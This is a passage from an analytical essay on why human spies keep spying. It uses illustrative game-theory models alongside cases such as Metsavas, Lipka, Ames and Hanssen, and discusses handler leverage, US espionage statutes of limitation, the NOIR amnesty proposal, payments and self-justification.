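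A simple game between the spy and the service makes this clearer. The spy moves first and either continues or quits. If he quits, the service either keeps quiet or exposes him. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome for that player.

| Outcome | Spy | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Spy continues | −3 | 10 |
| Spy quits, service keeps quiet | 0 | 3 |
| Spy quits, service exposes him | −20 | −1 |

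If the spy continues, the danger and strain outweigh his pay by 3, and the service gains 10 in secrets. If he quits and the service keeps quiet, the 30% chance that he will come back and supply those secrets is worth 3 to the service. If it exposes him instead, it loses 2 through lost methods and embarrassment but gains 1 by frightening its other spies, for a total of −1.

Once the spy has quit, the service does better by keeping quiet than by exposing him. A spy who knew these numbers would therefore quit and suffer no consequences.

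If a source has stopped producing and will certainly never resume, keeping quiet is worth 0 to the service and exposing him is still worth −1, so the service has much less to lose by carrying out the threat. If it had many other spies to frighten, and the gain from frightening them rose above 2, it would expose him. The threat is therefore most credible against a source who has stopped for good, but it is of limited use there because he has nothing more to give. The case is different for a source who still has access but flatly refuses to use it.

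A spy who wants to stop may be making a mistake if he refuses flatly. If he instead pleads illness, or complains that he can't get at the files at the moment, he still looks like someone who might return, which gives the service a reason to leave him alone. Charney's dormant spies, who produce less and hope the handler will lose interest, may have understood this.

A real spy doesn't know the numbers, which helps the handler a great deal. With these payoffs, the spy should continue if he thinks the chance of being exposed if he quits is above 15%, because 15% of 20 is 3. The threat of exposure can therefore keep him working if he puts the chance at 20%, even if the service would never expose him. The handler may not even need to mention the threat, and doing so could push an angry spy into going to his own authorities first.

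### The hold on Deniss Metsavas

Deniss Metsavas, an Estonian artillery officer, spied for the GRU for about ten years. Defense One's *The Making of a Russian Spy* (2019), republished from *The Atlantic*, gives his account of how the agency kept him working. Russian officers got him to promise to cooperate in 2007 by confronting him with a rape accusation after he spent a night with a woman he had met in Smolensk. He came to see the encounter as a trap. The officers then left him alone for a year.

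Metsavas began regular work in St Petersburg in December 2008, with a handler he knew only as Anton. The Russians asked such easy questions that he thought they were amateurs. For example, they asked how many howitzers Estonia had, which he could have looked up on the internet. He accepted a small sum for expenses, which he later regarded as the first step. The Russians also kept asking about his mother's flower business and his father's health. He took this as a threat to his parents, though the Russians never made one explicitly.

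As Metsavas's career advanced, Anton asked him harder questions and grew especially interested in American and British weapons stored in Estonia. In 2012, Metsavas went to Afghanistan on three times his normal pay. He came back with enough savings to think about leaving the army, and in the summer of 2013 he told Anton that he wanted to stop spying.

Anton replied that the GRU had recruited Metsavas's father, Pjotr Volin. Its officers had visited Volin near Vladivostok while his son was in Afghanistan, and he had agreed to help in return for money for his wife's medical treatment. ERR News' *Traitor Deniss Metsavas opens up to American magazine The Atlantic* suggests that the GRU may have expected Metsavas to try to leave. The GRU may also have wanted a second way to pressure him, whatever his plans were.

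A threat to expose Metsavas was weak because carrying it out would have lost the GRU its source in the Estonian army. Once his father was involved, the GRU could have put pressure on Metsavas by stopping the money for the treatment instead. Confessing also became much harder, because he would have had to turn in his father too.

The arrangement continued even after Metsavas could no longer travel freely to Russia. In 2014 Russia seized an Estonian security officer near the border, and Estonia told its military personnel not to go to Russia. Metsavas now needed his commander's permission to cross. A few years earlier, this would have ended the meetings and given him a good excuse to stop. But his father, Volin, had moved back to Tallinn, and in 2016 he started carrying the stolen material to Anton.

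By then Metsavas had another reason not to confess, unrelated to his handler. In 2015 he learned that he was going to be a father, which he called the point of no return. Estonian officers arrested him in 2018 after he dropped his young son at nursery school. A court sentenced him to 15 and a half years and Volin to six, according to The Moscow Times' *Two Estonians Convicted of Spying for Russia* (2019).

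Metsavas gave this account in the Estonian security service's interrogation room, with at least one of its officers listening. A convicted traitor looks better if someone forced him, so the interviewer seems too generous in thinking that Metsavas had little apparent incentive to lie. The account also suits the security service, which looks better if it has beaten a ruthless opponent. The service's director general, Arnold Sinisalu, put more weight on Metsavas's own actions, telling reporters that Metsavas had cut off his own escape route, according to Eesti.ca.

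Metsavas worked with Anton for more than four years and, by his own account, heard no explicit threat in that time. He could have reported it all when he was home in Estonia. His behaviour in 2013 is harder to explain without coercion. He had savings and wanted to leave, but he stayed after he heard about his father. The GRU's leverage was probably decisive from then on, and less important before.

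### How much leverage can explain

Many spies have more control than Metsavas did. Another of Serov's volunteers, X, brought secret documents to a Soviet embassy house but refused to do it again, so the GRU agreed to use dead drops. Serov thought X was right and that the officers should never have asked him to. According to Cherkashin, Robert Hanssen kept even his name from the Russians, which made it hard for them to blackmail him.

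Services also let sources go. The GRU dropped one of Serov's volunteers, whose first document had proved valuable, after a cable warned that further contact was risky. Burkett describes agents who burn out, break down or decide they can't continue. Some stop producing, and others make so many mistakes that their case officers suspend the relationship for everyone's safety. According to the notes on the 1969 manual, one reason for constant recruiting is that some agents drop out naturally and the service removes others. Neither Burkett nor the notes give numbers, but handlers evidently did not expect to keep all their agents.

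Threats probably explain only a small share of long spying careers. They matter when a spy wants to stop and the service knows who he is and can reach him or his family. Metsavas was in that position in 2013. Ames does not seem to have been in that position in June 1985, when he went back to the KGB with more than it had asked for. Most of the Americans in Herbig's count volunteered, so blackmail can't have started their spying. Nobody seems to have counted how many were threatened later.

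Friendly handling probably affects many more spies, because it turns occasional sales into a routine and gives them a handler they don't want to disappoint. It is very hard to judge how many extra years of spying it adds, because handlers put the most effort into sources who are already productive, and many of those would have kept going with a worse handler.

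## Fear of exposure and the price of confessing

A spy whose handler would let him go still has to fear his own government. He remains guilty of passing secrets even after he stops, and American prosecutors can charge him for as long as he lives.

### Old crimes under American law

Prosecutors must bring charges for most federal crimes within five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statute of Limitation in Federal Criminal Cases*. The limits for espionage are longer and depend on which of two sections of the US Code applies.

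Section 793 covers people who gather, pass on or lose national defence information, and LSU Law's *Espionage Act* gives the maximum prison term as ten years. Section 794 covers people who deliver such information to a foreign government, or try to. They face death, life in prison or a prison term of any number of years, according to the statutory text in PocketLaw's *Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government*.

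The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* gives ten years as the limitation period for both sections. But a note in the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information* treats capital offences separately, and the U.S. Code's *Capital offenses* (2024) sets no time limit for offences punishable by death. An insider who handed secret papers to a foreign officer may therefore be open to prosecution for life, whereas an official who carelessly lost the same papers can no longer be prosecuted after ten years.

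Prosecutors can't easily get a death sentence, because the jury, or the judge if there is no jury, must first make a specific finding, as PolicyRisk's *Gathering or Delivering Defense Information to Aid Foreign Government* explains. For a spy who has stopped, the death penalty probably matters most because it removes the time limit on prosecution. In 1981 one defendant argued that section 794 was no longer punishable by death, since the Supreme Court had ruled in 1972 against death penalties that left the choice entirely to the sentencer, and that the ordinary five-year limit should therefore protect him. The judge refused to dismiss the charges, in a ruling published as Counsel Stack's *Opinion and Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Indictment*.

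An American spy can be prosecuted no matter how long ago he stopped, but West Germany had a five-year time limit for ordinary espionage and a longer one for treason. A West German who spied for the Stasi could therefore gain by stopping, because each year without spying brought him closer to safety and another delivery would delay it.

### Robert Lipka's arrest

In 1964 the US Army sent Robert Lipka, then 19, to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. As a clerk in the central communications room, he took classified reports off the teleprinters and delivered or destroyed them. In September 1965 he offered to sell such reports to the Soviet embassy. The KGB paid him about $27,000, four times his annual salary, according to Thompson (2026) in *Former Intelligence Analyst Arrested for Espionage (23 FEB 1996)*.

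Lipka left the NSA in August 1967 and took numerous documents with him. He may have gone on selling these into the early 1970s, and the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-GI Charged as Soviet Spy in Cold War Era* reported that the charges later brought against him extended to the middle of that decade. He eventually broke off contact and, to discourage the KGB from coming back, claimed to have been a double agent for the Americans all along. The KGB didn't believe him but seems to have left him alone. He took a degree in education, became a schoolteacher, and lived in Pennsylvania for two decades without anyone in authority suspecting him.

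He stopped partly because he lost access and partly by choice, since he still had documents to sell when he ended the arrangement.

Three people gave Lipka away by revealing what he had already done. Vasili Mitrokhin, an archivist for Soviet foreign intelligence, defected to Britain in 1992 and gave the British documents that implicated Lipka. Lipka's former wife reported him in 1993. In 1994 Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, published a memoir that mentioned an unnamed American soldier whose age and dates at the NSA matched Lipka's.

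In a 1993 FBI false-flag operation, agent Dimitry Droujinsky posed as a Russian officer who wanted to renew contact with Lipka. Lipka complained that he had never received some of his money, admitted what he had done in the 1960s, and offered to hand over papers he still had. The FBI paid him $10,000 to keep him talking. In a 2017 account on the blog jfkcountercoup2, Lipka seems to have thought he could no longer be prosecuted. When Droujinsky told him that the United States has no time limit on prosecuting espionage, Lipka answered that whatever the law was, he would never admit to anything.

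He kept this up for more than a year after his arrest in February 1996. In May 1997, he cried in court and pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy. He had faced a possible death sentence, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Soldier Admits Guilt As Spy*, and the plea agreement limited his prison term to 18 years. He served nine and had to pay the FBI $10,000. He would probably have been harder to convict if he had refused to meet Droujinsky, but nothing he did after he stopped spying could have removed his traces from the Soviet archive.

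David Boone, another former Army analyst, walked into the Soviet embassy in 1988 and was paid $60,000 over three years of spying, until retirement ended his access. The FBI caught him with a sting in late 1998, and a court sentenced him in February 1999 to 24 years and four months. It isn't clear how the FBI first identified him. ClearanceJobs' *FBI Sting Operation Led to Prison for Cash Strapped Russian Spy* (2022) suggests the lead came from Mitrokhin's documents or another Russian source.

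Of course, these two cases are known only because someone found the men out, so they make silence look riskier than it is.

### Why a second act can cost less than the first

Both men were still in danger long after they stopped spying. If stopping makes a spy only a little safer, he may as well continue for the money. An illustrative model, in which all the numbers are invented, shows when this reasoning works.

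Suppose a clerk will have two chances to sell a secret document before he moves to another job. If the authorities catch him, he loses 100, whether he sold one document or two. Selling the first creates a 20% chance that they will eventually catch him, and selling the second raises that to 25%. Each sale is worth 8 to him, counting money and any other benefits.

A second sale adds little risk because the first has already put the insider in a foreign service's files. A defector who has read the file will expose him whether it lists one document or two. The second sale still carries some risk, because he has to get another document out of the building and deliver it.

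The first sale carries an expected loss of 20 (20% of 100) and earns the clerk 8, so he would do better to stay honest. But suppose he makes it anyway, in a crisis or because he misjudged the risk. He now faces the expected loss of 20 whether or not he sells again. A second sale adds only 5 to that loss and earns him another 8, so he gains by making it. If he confesses instead, he ends the uncertainty but certainly loses his job and probably his freedom, a loss of, say, 60.

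| What he does after the first sale | Expected loss from then on |
|---|---|
| Stops and stays silent | 20 |
| Sells once more, then stays silent | 25 − 8 = 17 |
| Confesses | 60 |

A man who should never have started spying therefore has good reason to continue, even though his character hasn't changed and nobody has threatened him, which makes this a very pure example of state dependence.

A scare about the past doesn't change the clerk's choice between stopping and selling again. If he hears that an officer from his handler's service has defected, he might put the chance of exposure for the first sale at 40% instead of 20%. His expected loss would then be 40 if he stopped and 45 − 8, or 37, if he sold again, so he would still sell. A scare about the next delivery can change his choice. If he thinks someone is watching the photocopier, and the second sale would add more than 8 percentage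 points to his risk, he does better to skip it. This may be why frightened spies pause and later resume. Confessing, which carries a loss of 60, becomes his best choice only once he thinks the chance of exposure for the first sale is above 63%.

The result also depends on the penalty being flat. If the clerk would lose 100 when caught after one sale but 120 when caught after two, selling twice would carry an expected loss of 30 (25% of 120). The second sale would add 10 to the 20 he already faces, more than the 8 he earns from it, so he would stop after the first. Even a rise from 100 to 113 would be enough, because the extra penalty applies to the whole 25% chance of being caught, not just the 5 percentage points added by the second sale.

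American law leaves limited room for punishment to rise with further spying, since section 794 allows a life sentence for a single delivery. Actual sentences vary. Boone got 24 years for about three years of spying, and the sailor Jinchao Wei got less than 17 for about 18 months. But sentences also depend on plea bargains and on what the spy gave away, and few spies could probably say how much one more document would add to theirs.

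Harsher penalties across the board would also make the clerk stop. If the penalty for being caught were 200, the second sale would add 10 to his expected loss and would no longer be worth it. This is a problem for Irvin's argument that the threat of severe punishment gave Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer who spied for the GRU, less reason to stop. Irvin thinks Delisle could only turn himself in and almost certainly go to prison, or carry on and hope for the best. A heavier penalty does make confessing worse. But Delisle could also have stopped and said nothing, and a heavier penalty makes that more attractive compared with carrying on.

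The clerk's limit of two chances to sell also matters. If he had more, each sale after the first would leave him 3 better off, so he would be even after five sales and ahead after six. Someone who expected a long career might therefore decide at the outset that spying was worth it. He would keep going for the same reason he started, without feeling trapped. From outside, he would look just like the clerk who blundered into his first sale and then found that stopping gained him nothing.

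### Ames between April and June 1985

In early 1985, Aldrich Ames was the CIA's counterintelligence branch chief for Soviet operations. He was getting divorced and had debts, though he later admitted the debts had not left him truly desperate. He first considered spying between December 1984 and February 1985, and by April he had worked out what he called a scam to get money from the KGB.

Ames planned to sell the KGB information it already had. On 16 April he left an envelope at the Soviet embassy with a note about two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA. The CIA believed that the KGB controlled all of them, so Ames considered the information essentially worthless. He asked for $50,000 and, to prove who he was, enclosed a page from an internal CIA directory with his real name highlighted.

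If Ames's account of what he handed over is right, he had given away almost no secrets but had taken on most of a spy's risk, because the KGB now had his name in writing. On 15 May a KGB officer passed him a note agreeing to the price, and two days later he had the cash.

Ames had meant to stop there. He told Senator Dennis DeConcini, who chaired the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, that he had then realized the enormity of what he had done and felt he had crossed a line he "could never step back" over. He compared the weeks that followed to sleepwalking. They ended on 13 June, when he identified the CIA's and FBI's best sources to the KGB. CIA officials testified that they knew of no other single meeting at which the KGB had received so much sensitive material.

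Ames admitted that part of his aim was to get rid of people who could expose him. Most spies can have only a vague idea of who those people are, but Ames knew many of the most likely ones by name because his job was to keep track of them.

In the model, a second sale always adds to the risk. Suppose instead that half of the clerk's 20% risk comes from informants whom he could betray. If he names them in his second sale, his risk falls by 10 points and rises by the usual 5, leaving it at 15%. The sale now earns him 8 and also saves him 5. Fear of exposure, which should deter him, now gives him a reason to commit a much worse crime.

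This worked less well for Ames, because the arrests that followed alerted the CIA. By the end of 1985 its Soviet division knew that Howard's betrayal could not explain all the losses. But on the day Ames handed over his list, the KGB broke up a meeting in the Soviet Union between a CIA officer and one of the sources on it. The committee presumes that Howard had already betrayed him.

There are reasons to be careful with Ames's story too. In the same answer to DeConcini, he said that underneath everything was his belief that he could have as much money as he would ever need. He also told FBI investigators that, in hindsight, he had left his first approach open-ended so that the Soviets would expect more from him. According to an FBI official, Ames decided to continue once the $50,000 arrived. In these accounts, he sounds more like a man who had found a good customer than one in shock, though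 he may well have been both, and he said he was still puzzled.

Fear probably explains what Aldrich Ames handed over in June 1985 better than it explains why he kept spying for the next nine years. He had a strong motive to name the people who could expose him, but the KGB was arresting them within months, which reduced that threat.

If Ames had confessed in late May, he would have lost his career and very likely gone to prison. The CIA would have benefited greatly, since the only cases he had betrayed by then were ones it thought the KGB was running anyway. Several people have proposed offering spies in that position better terms for confessing.

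### Lowering the price of confessing

The idea of an amnesty for spies dates back to at least 1985, Ames's first year of spying. That October, with the Walker ring in custody and Howard on the run, the New York Daily News' *Amnesty for spies* (1985) recommended a plan by Alexander Jason, a former intelligence official, and called it so novel that it just might work.

David Charney has developed the most detailed proposal for letting spies turn themselves in. He wants the US government to set up a National Office for Intelligence Reconciliation, or NOIR, in a discreet place away from any agency's headquarters. A spy who turned himself in there would have to disclose truthfully everything he had passed on. In return, he would not go to prison, and the government would spare his family and his agency publicity by not disclosing the case.

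A spy who accepted the offer would still lose his job and security clearance and have to repay any monetary damage he had caused, according to Stein (2014) in *Building a Better Mole Trap*. Charney later added heavy fines, lifelong monitoring of the spy's finances and perhaps a new identity under strict watch, according to Stein's *CIA, FBI Traitors Should Be Lured Back With Promise of No Jail*. NOIR4USA's *The Challenges and a New Solution* makes clear that the offer would be open only to spies whom nobody had yet identified. Spies caught in the usual way would face the same sentences as now.

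In the model, a clerk who has sold one document loses 20 if he stays silent and 17 if he sells another and then stays silent. If the loss from confessing falls from 60 to 15, confessing is his best choice. The government then learns what it has lost, and he never sells the second document.

The clerk who hasn't sold anything yet can make the same calculation. Without the offer, his best plan if he starts is to sell twice and keep quiet, which loses him 9 in total (25 minus two gains of 8). With the offer, he can sell once and confess, which reduces the loss to 7 but still makes starting a mistake. However, someone with a grudge against his employer, who would get satisfaction worth an extra 8 from betraying it once, would stay honest without the offer and start spying with it.

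A former senior counterintelligence official, a friend of Charney's who would not be named, told Stein that NOIR would substantially lower the bar to spying: "Sell secrets. Get rich. If it isn't working, then pull the plug." Kevin Hulbert, a former CIA operations officer, compared the plan to offering serial killers amnesty if they agree to stop killing. Mike Rochford, a retired FBI spy catcher, called it totally absurd in a country with the rule of law.

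The anonymous official's objection is the most worrying because it includes a plan that the comparison above left out. If confessing always costs 15, the clerk can sell both documents for 16, then confess and still come out ahead, as long as nobody identifies him first. A fixed-price amnesty would therefore reward a spy for waiting to confess.

In theory, confiscation can fix this. Suppose the clerk has to give back everything he earned and take further punishment worth 7. The total penalty is still 15 after one sale but rises to 23 after two, so the second sale gains him nothing and gives investigators more time to find him. Charney's terms include confiscating the money, but confiscation can't undo the pleasure of revenge or recover what a spy has already spent.

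Charney grants that his plan might weaken deterrence somewhat. NOIR4USA's *Rationales for the NOIR Concept* argues that the benefits would outweigh this, and that spies caught in the usual way should face punishments at least as harsh as today's. It compares the current policy to sheepdogs that frighten a flock from every side except the one where the pen is. On this view, fear of punishment is useful only if spies have somewhere safe to go.

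The model supports his argument here. When the price of confessing is 60, confessing is the clerk's best choice only if he believes the chance of exposure for his first sale is above 63%. When the price is 15, that threshold falls to 18%. Warnings that would otherwise only make him miserable could then lead him to confess.

Charney also doubts that the present policy works well, because there never seems to be a shortage of new spies. This is a weak argument, since no count includes the people who thought about spying but were too frightened to try it. The supply of spies could be steady whether deterrence is strong or weak.

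Charney's comparison with the Mafia is better. The US witness protection programme offered mobsters a safe way out in exchange for their testimony, and it also struggled at first. But many of the mobsters who accepted were already facing charges, and Charney would turn away a spy already facing them. Mobsters could also help convict their bosses, whereas a spy's boss is a foreign intelligence officer who often has diplomatic immunity and can go home.

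Charney also asks what leverage the government has to make a spy who already has a life sentence cooperate with the damage assessment, the work of finding out exactly what he gave away. In practice, prosecutors often bargain for cooperation before sentencing. Ames agreed to cooperate fully as part of a plea deal that also covered his wife, who got 63 months. The government can therefore get a spy's account without promising him freedom, but it gets that account years late, and Charney's complaint about the delay is stronger.

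### Who would accept the offer

The effect of an amnesty depends on how many spies would use it and how many people it would tempt to start spying. Suppose ten spies would each make ten deliveries over their careers, and the offer persuades one of them to confess after the first. That prevents nine deliveries out of a hundred. One newcomer who started because of the offer but never used it would add ten. If five of the ten spies confessed after their first delivery, the offer would prevent 45 deliveries, and five such newcomers would cancel the benefit. Nobody knows how many spies would confess or how many people would start, because the United States has never made a standing offer of this kind.

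Limiting amnesty to spies who haven't been identified could discourage confessions, because a spy can't tell whether investigators already have his name. In the model, if he thinks there is even a 3% chance that they do, confessing carries an expected loss of more than 17, since he might confess and go to prison anyway. Selling another document then looks better. The government could avoid this problem by accepting anyone who comes forward before an investigator confronts him, but it would sometimes have to let off someone it was about to arrest, which the FBI would hate.

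A spy would also have to trust the promise. Because the cases would stay secret, he could not check how the office had treated the last person who confessed.

Frank Figliuzzi, a former head of FBI counterintelligence, had a visceral reaction against leniency for traitors, but told Stein that Charney had overcome virtually all his objections. He thinks NOIR would work best with the worst spies, such as Ames and Robert Hanssen, because they had misgivings. Michelle Van Cleave, another former senior counterintelligence official, found the ideas creative and worth serious study, but wanted others to test them against real counterespionage work.

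Ames is a doubtful example for Figliuzzi's purpose. If his account is true, he had his misgivings in the four weeks between the payment on 17 May and the delivery on 13 June. Charney himself says that remorse comes only after a honeymoon of one to several months following recruitment. Ames made his most damaging delivery eight weeks after his first approach. To prevent it, the office would have had to reach him in those first weeks, when he was most frightened but had just discovered how easily the KGB would pay.

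## Payments and the spy's dependence on them

Ames asked the KGB for $50,000, slightly more than he owed. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, he had taken on $33,350 in credit card bills and other debts in his divorce and agreed to pay his wife another $12,600 in instalments. The KGB's first payment would have cleared all of this, so if he had been spying only to get out of debt, he could have stopped in May 1985.

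A spy comes to depend on the payments when he starts spending money he expects from the next delivery. He pays off his debts, then takes on monthly expenses such as a bigger house, school fees or support for relatives. If he stopped spying, he would have to give some of these up, and the people who had got used to them would notice.

In the version of the earlier model with a heavier penalty for selling twice, the clerk stopped after the first sale because the second was worth 8 to him but added 10 to his expected loss. Suppose he had used the first payment as a deposit on a house, and would lose the house if he missed the next mortgage payment. The second sale would then be worth 12 to him, so he would sell again even though it would still add 10 to his expected loss.

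Dependence on payments is a form of state dependence, because the first payment makes the next one harder to do without. By contrast, a spy who sells a document for $20,000 this year and another next year simply because he likes money is responding twice to the same offer, and his persistence comes from a stable disposition.

### Ames's income and spending

At a typical meeting the KGB gave Ames between $20,000 and $50,000 in cash, first in Washington and then in Rome, where the CIA posted him from 1986 to 1989. By May 1989 he had received more than $1.8 million, or roughly $450,000 a year, while the CIA was paying him less than $70,000 a year. The KGB had once paid only $3,000 for the secret manual of an American spy satellite, according to The Moscow Times' *The Spy Plot Thickens*, but in 1983 its foreign intelligence chief told officers in the field to use money more boldly.

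Ames spent at least $1,397,300 between April 1985 and November 1993, more than four times his take-home pay of $336,164. The largest single item was a house in Virginia, which he bought for $540,000 in cash. His running costs illustrate dependence better than the house does, because an owner with no mortgage can live on less. He paid $455,000 in credit card bills, ran up telephone bills of $5,000 a month in Rome, paid his wife Rosario's university fees and supported her family in Colombia.

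His income fell after he returned to Washington in 1989, because he and the Russians now used dead drops, which held less paper and cash than they could exchange at a meeting. The committee puts his total receipts at about $2.5 million, so he got perhaps $150,000 a year in this period, a third of what he got before. In June 1992 he wrote to the Russians that his "most immediate need" was money. He had sold some stock and a certificate of deposit to cover ordinary expenses, and he asked for up to $100,000. In another letter that year, he complained that he would have to work harder because he had lost access to the best material. In May 1993 he urgently requested cash and received it four days later.

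These letters are the best evidence that Ames depended on the payments, because he wrote them while he was still spying. They also contradict his later statement that he never asked for money again after his first approach. But anyone asking for more money has a reason to exaggerate his hardship, and Ames still had investments, which he was selling. During his years in Rome he had put at least $950,000 into Swiss accounts, enough to buy the house and have about ten years' take-home pay left over. He could have afforded to stop in 1989 if he had been willing to live like other CIA officers.

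By 1992 the money also mattered to other people. Rosario found out about the spying that summer, and both of them said she begged him to stop. He told her that breaking off would put them in danger and that her mother would suffer financially. In The Moscow Times' *Anger and Abuse*, she says he repeatedly promised to quit. FBI officials who listened to the couple's telephone calls thought she was encouraging him so she could keep enjoying the money. She may well have begged him to stop at some times and encouraged him at others.

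Ames gave another explanation in a later interview, which Herbig quotes. He said the money mattered to him less for what it could buy than as proof that "Rick Ames was not a failure". This fits Charney's theory that insider spies are escaping a private sense of failure. If this is true, a smaller house would have been painful to him even if he could live in it comfortably.

### Money held in Moscow

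A service may defer some of a spy's pay, telling him that it is keeping the money for him. In late 1985 the KGB told Ames that it would hold $2 million for him on top of his regular cash. He said the promise "sealed his cooperation". The promise came months after he went back in June with the names of the CIA's sources, so it can't explain why he did that, but it may have helped to keep him spying afterwards.

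A spy who quits keeps the cash he has already received but may lose his deferred pay. Suppose a service tells a spy that it is holding $1 million for him. He thinks he has a 40% chance of getting it if he keeps the service happy until he retires, and a 10% chance if he quits now. Quitting would cut his expected payout from $400,000 to $100,000, costing him $300,000 on average. This cost grows with the balance, even though the service hasn't yet paid him any of it.

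The spy also has good reasons to doubt the promise. Once he retires and has no more secrets to offer, the service can save $1 million by not paying him. It might pay anyway to protect its reputation with its other spies, but they are unlikely to find out whether it did. If he thinks his chance of getting the money is 5% whether or not he keeps spying, the balance gives him no reason to continue.

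Services have a more innocent reason to hold money back, since a spy can't easily use large amounts of cash. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence specialist, wrote to the KGB in October 1985 and asked for $100,000. The next month he told his handlers that he had little use for more than that, because he could not easily spend, store or invest it. He suggested diamonds instead, and later returned two of them for cash.

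The FBI agent Pluta writes in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* that the KGB also put money for Hanssen in a Moscow bank and told him it would earn 6 to 7% interest. In 1989 he asked for a Swiss account, where he could presumably have checked the balance, but the KGB refused.

| | Ames | Hanssen |
|---|---|---|
| Received | about $2.5 million | over $600,000 in cash and diamonds |
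| Said to be held for him | $1.9 million in 1993 | about $800,000 in 1999 |

Neither man seems to have collected any of the money held for him. Hanssen's held money was more than half of what the Russians said he had earned. Ames was arrested three months after hearing about the $1.9 million and forfeited his earnings. He died in prison in January 2026, according to *Aldrich Ames and Me* by the former CIA officer Colin Thompson (2026).

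The figures are odd. Four years after promising Ames $2 million, the KGB gave him a statement showing only $900,000 set aside. Pluta dates three deposits to Hanssen's account, totaling $200,000. At 7% interest, they would have grown to about $430,000 by October 1999, a little over half of what the Russians told him he had. There may have been other deposits, or someone may have chosen a figure to encourage him. The Soviet Union had also collapsed in the meantime, and in 2000 the Russians felt the need to assure Hanssen that events at home had not affected their resources.

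Hanssen did not believe the Russians were saving money for him in Moscow. He wrote back that both sides knew it was not really put away for him "except in some vague accounting sense", and later added that the Americans did the same to their own agents. But he kept collecting documents for the Russians. In his letters from that year, he complained much more about their silence than about his pay, so the money in Moscow was probably not what kept him spying.

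A handler can also offer a later reward without naming a sum. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, hoped for a well-paid consulting job after he left the government. His friend Tai Shen Kuo said he was setting up a defence consulting firm in Taiwan that would need partners like Bergersen. Kuo was really passing Bergersen's information to China. Bergersen also got some cash and trips to Las Vegas, but Herbig thinks the career he expected Kuo to provide may have mattered to him as much as the friendship.

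### How many spies get paid

Few spies have had an income like Ames's. Herbig found payment details for 172 of the 209 offenders she studied, and more than half of those 172 received nothing.

| Amount received | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | 41 | 34 |
| Under $10,000 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| $10,000 to $99,999 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
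| $1 million or more | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Like the duration figures, these include people who never got started. Of the 94 who received nothing, 46 were caught before they could deliver anything and get paid. Another 24 acted for a cause or another country and did not ask for money. Excluding the 46, the share who received something rises to 78 out of 126, or 62%. But only 18 of the 126, or one in seven, received $100,000 or more.

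A smaller sum can still matter to someone on a low salary. Robert Lipka's payments were large for an Army clerk, yet he eventually broke off contact.

The best-paid spies probably lasted longest, but this is weak evidence that they depended on the money, because a long career produces a large total even if the money did nothing to prolong it. In an older count of 115 cases in *Treason 101*, the largest sums usually built up over long periods. John Walker, one of the four who made $1 million or more, had about 20 years to earn it.

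Money has also become less dominant as a motive. Of the 67 people who began spying after 1990, 37 (55%) had money among their motives, compared with 60% of those who began before 1980 and 78% of those who began in the 1980s. Herbig's summary exaggerates the decline by giving the figure after 1990 as 28%, which is money's share of all the motives she recorded, and many people had several. The bigger change is in divided loyalties, her term for putting another country or cause first. Since 1990 this has been the only or main motive for 24 people, almost as many as the 25 who spied mainly for money.

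The drop had looked steeper a decade earlier. The Washington Times (2008) reported that only 10 of the 37 Americans then known to have spied since 1990 had done it mainly for money. PERSEREC also said that year that no American was known to have been paid for spying since 2000. But the FBI had arrested Bergersen that February, after filming Kuo putting a bundle of cash in his shirt pocket. By 2017 Herbig was also counting more kinds of offence, so the two reports are not strictly comparable.

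### Starting for money and continuing for it

Most of these motive figures describe why people began spying. Taylor and Snow (2010), in *Cold War Spies*, give money as the main motive in 55.4% of their cases, including people who were arrested before they received any. Nobody asked the spies whether their motive was still the same after several years of spying.

Money probably explains why spies start more often than why they continue for years. In well over half of Herbig's cases, it was at least part of the reason for starting, but few spies received enough for their families to live on. James Fondren, another of Kuo's sources, began writing papers for him in 1997 at $800 to $1,500 each, when Kuo was the only client of his new consulting business. Fondren presumably no longer needed the work after he took a senior government job in 2001, but he continued until 2008. His 30 papers earned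 him at most $45,000 in 11 years, or about $4,000 a year.

Spies who take no money can last even longer. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba out of commitment to its revolution. They continued for three decades, more than three times as long as Ames spied for the Russians. Ana Montes, who also spied for Cuba, told the court at her sentencing in 2002 that she had felt morally obliged to help the island defend itself. The Myerses' case shows that spies can continue for decades without pay. It is weaker evidence about spies like Ames, because the Myerses had no income from spying to become dependent on.

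A better test would be what spies do when the payments end. Ames's payments only shrank, and he asked for more. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal, gave Israel classified documents from 1979 to 1985 without taking money, although there are hints that somebody quietly looked after him in retirement. In November 1985 the FBI arrested Jonathan Pollard, a Navy analyst who shared a handler with Kadish, and the handler fled to Israel. Kadish stayed at the arsenal until 1990, and Herbig records no further spying. He had no lost income to replace, but Pollard's arrest would have been a good reason to stop even if he had been paid.

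## How spies justify what they have done

Most spies seem to convince themselves that they are doing nothing wrong, which money can't do for them. In 1983 the US intelligence agencies began Project Slammer, a study in which interviewers eventually questioned and psychologically assessed more than 40 imprisoned spies. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) covers the first cases, all of them men, most of whom had volunteered to spy. They did not think of themselves as traitors, and they usually kept spying with "some measure of comfort and self justification".

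### What spies believe when they start

When he began spying, the typical Slammer subject thought he was special and deserved better than he had. He saw no easier way out of his situation. He believed he was only doing what others often do, that the crime had no victim, and that he was not a bad person. He also kept his job and his spying separate in his mind, so he could still take credit for good work at the office.

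He also decided that the information couldn't be very important, because he could easily get round the security rules and someone would have protected important secrets better. On this reasoning, the easier a theft is, the less serious it must be, but an insider finds stealing easy mainly because his employer trusts him.

These justifications apparently came before the first delivery, or at least with it, since the interviewers were describing how spying starts. In their account, a man's options seem to narrow until espionage looks reasonable. He wonders whether to spy while working out how he would do it, and each line of thought reinforces the other.

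When a spy forms his justification matters for explaining why he continues. Suppose a clerk decides in January that selling a document would hurt nobody, sells one in March, and sells another in June. His belief helps explain both sales, but the first sale did not produce it. This is closer to a stable disposition than to state dependence. Self-justification is a form of state dependence only if the first act strengthens the belief or creates a new one.

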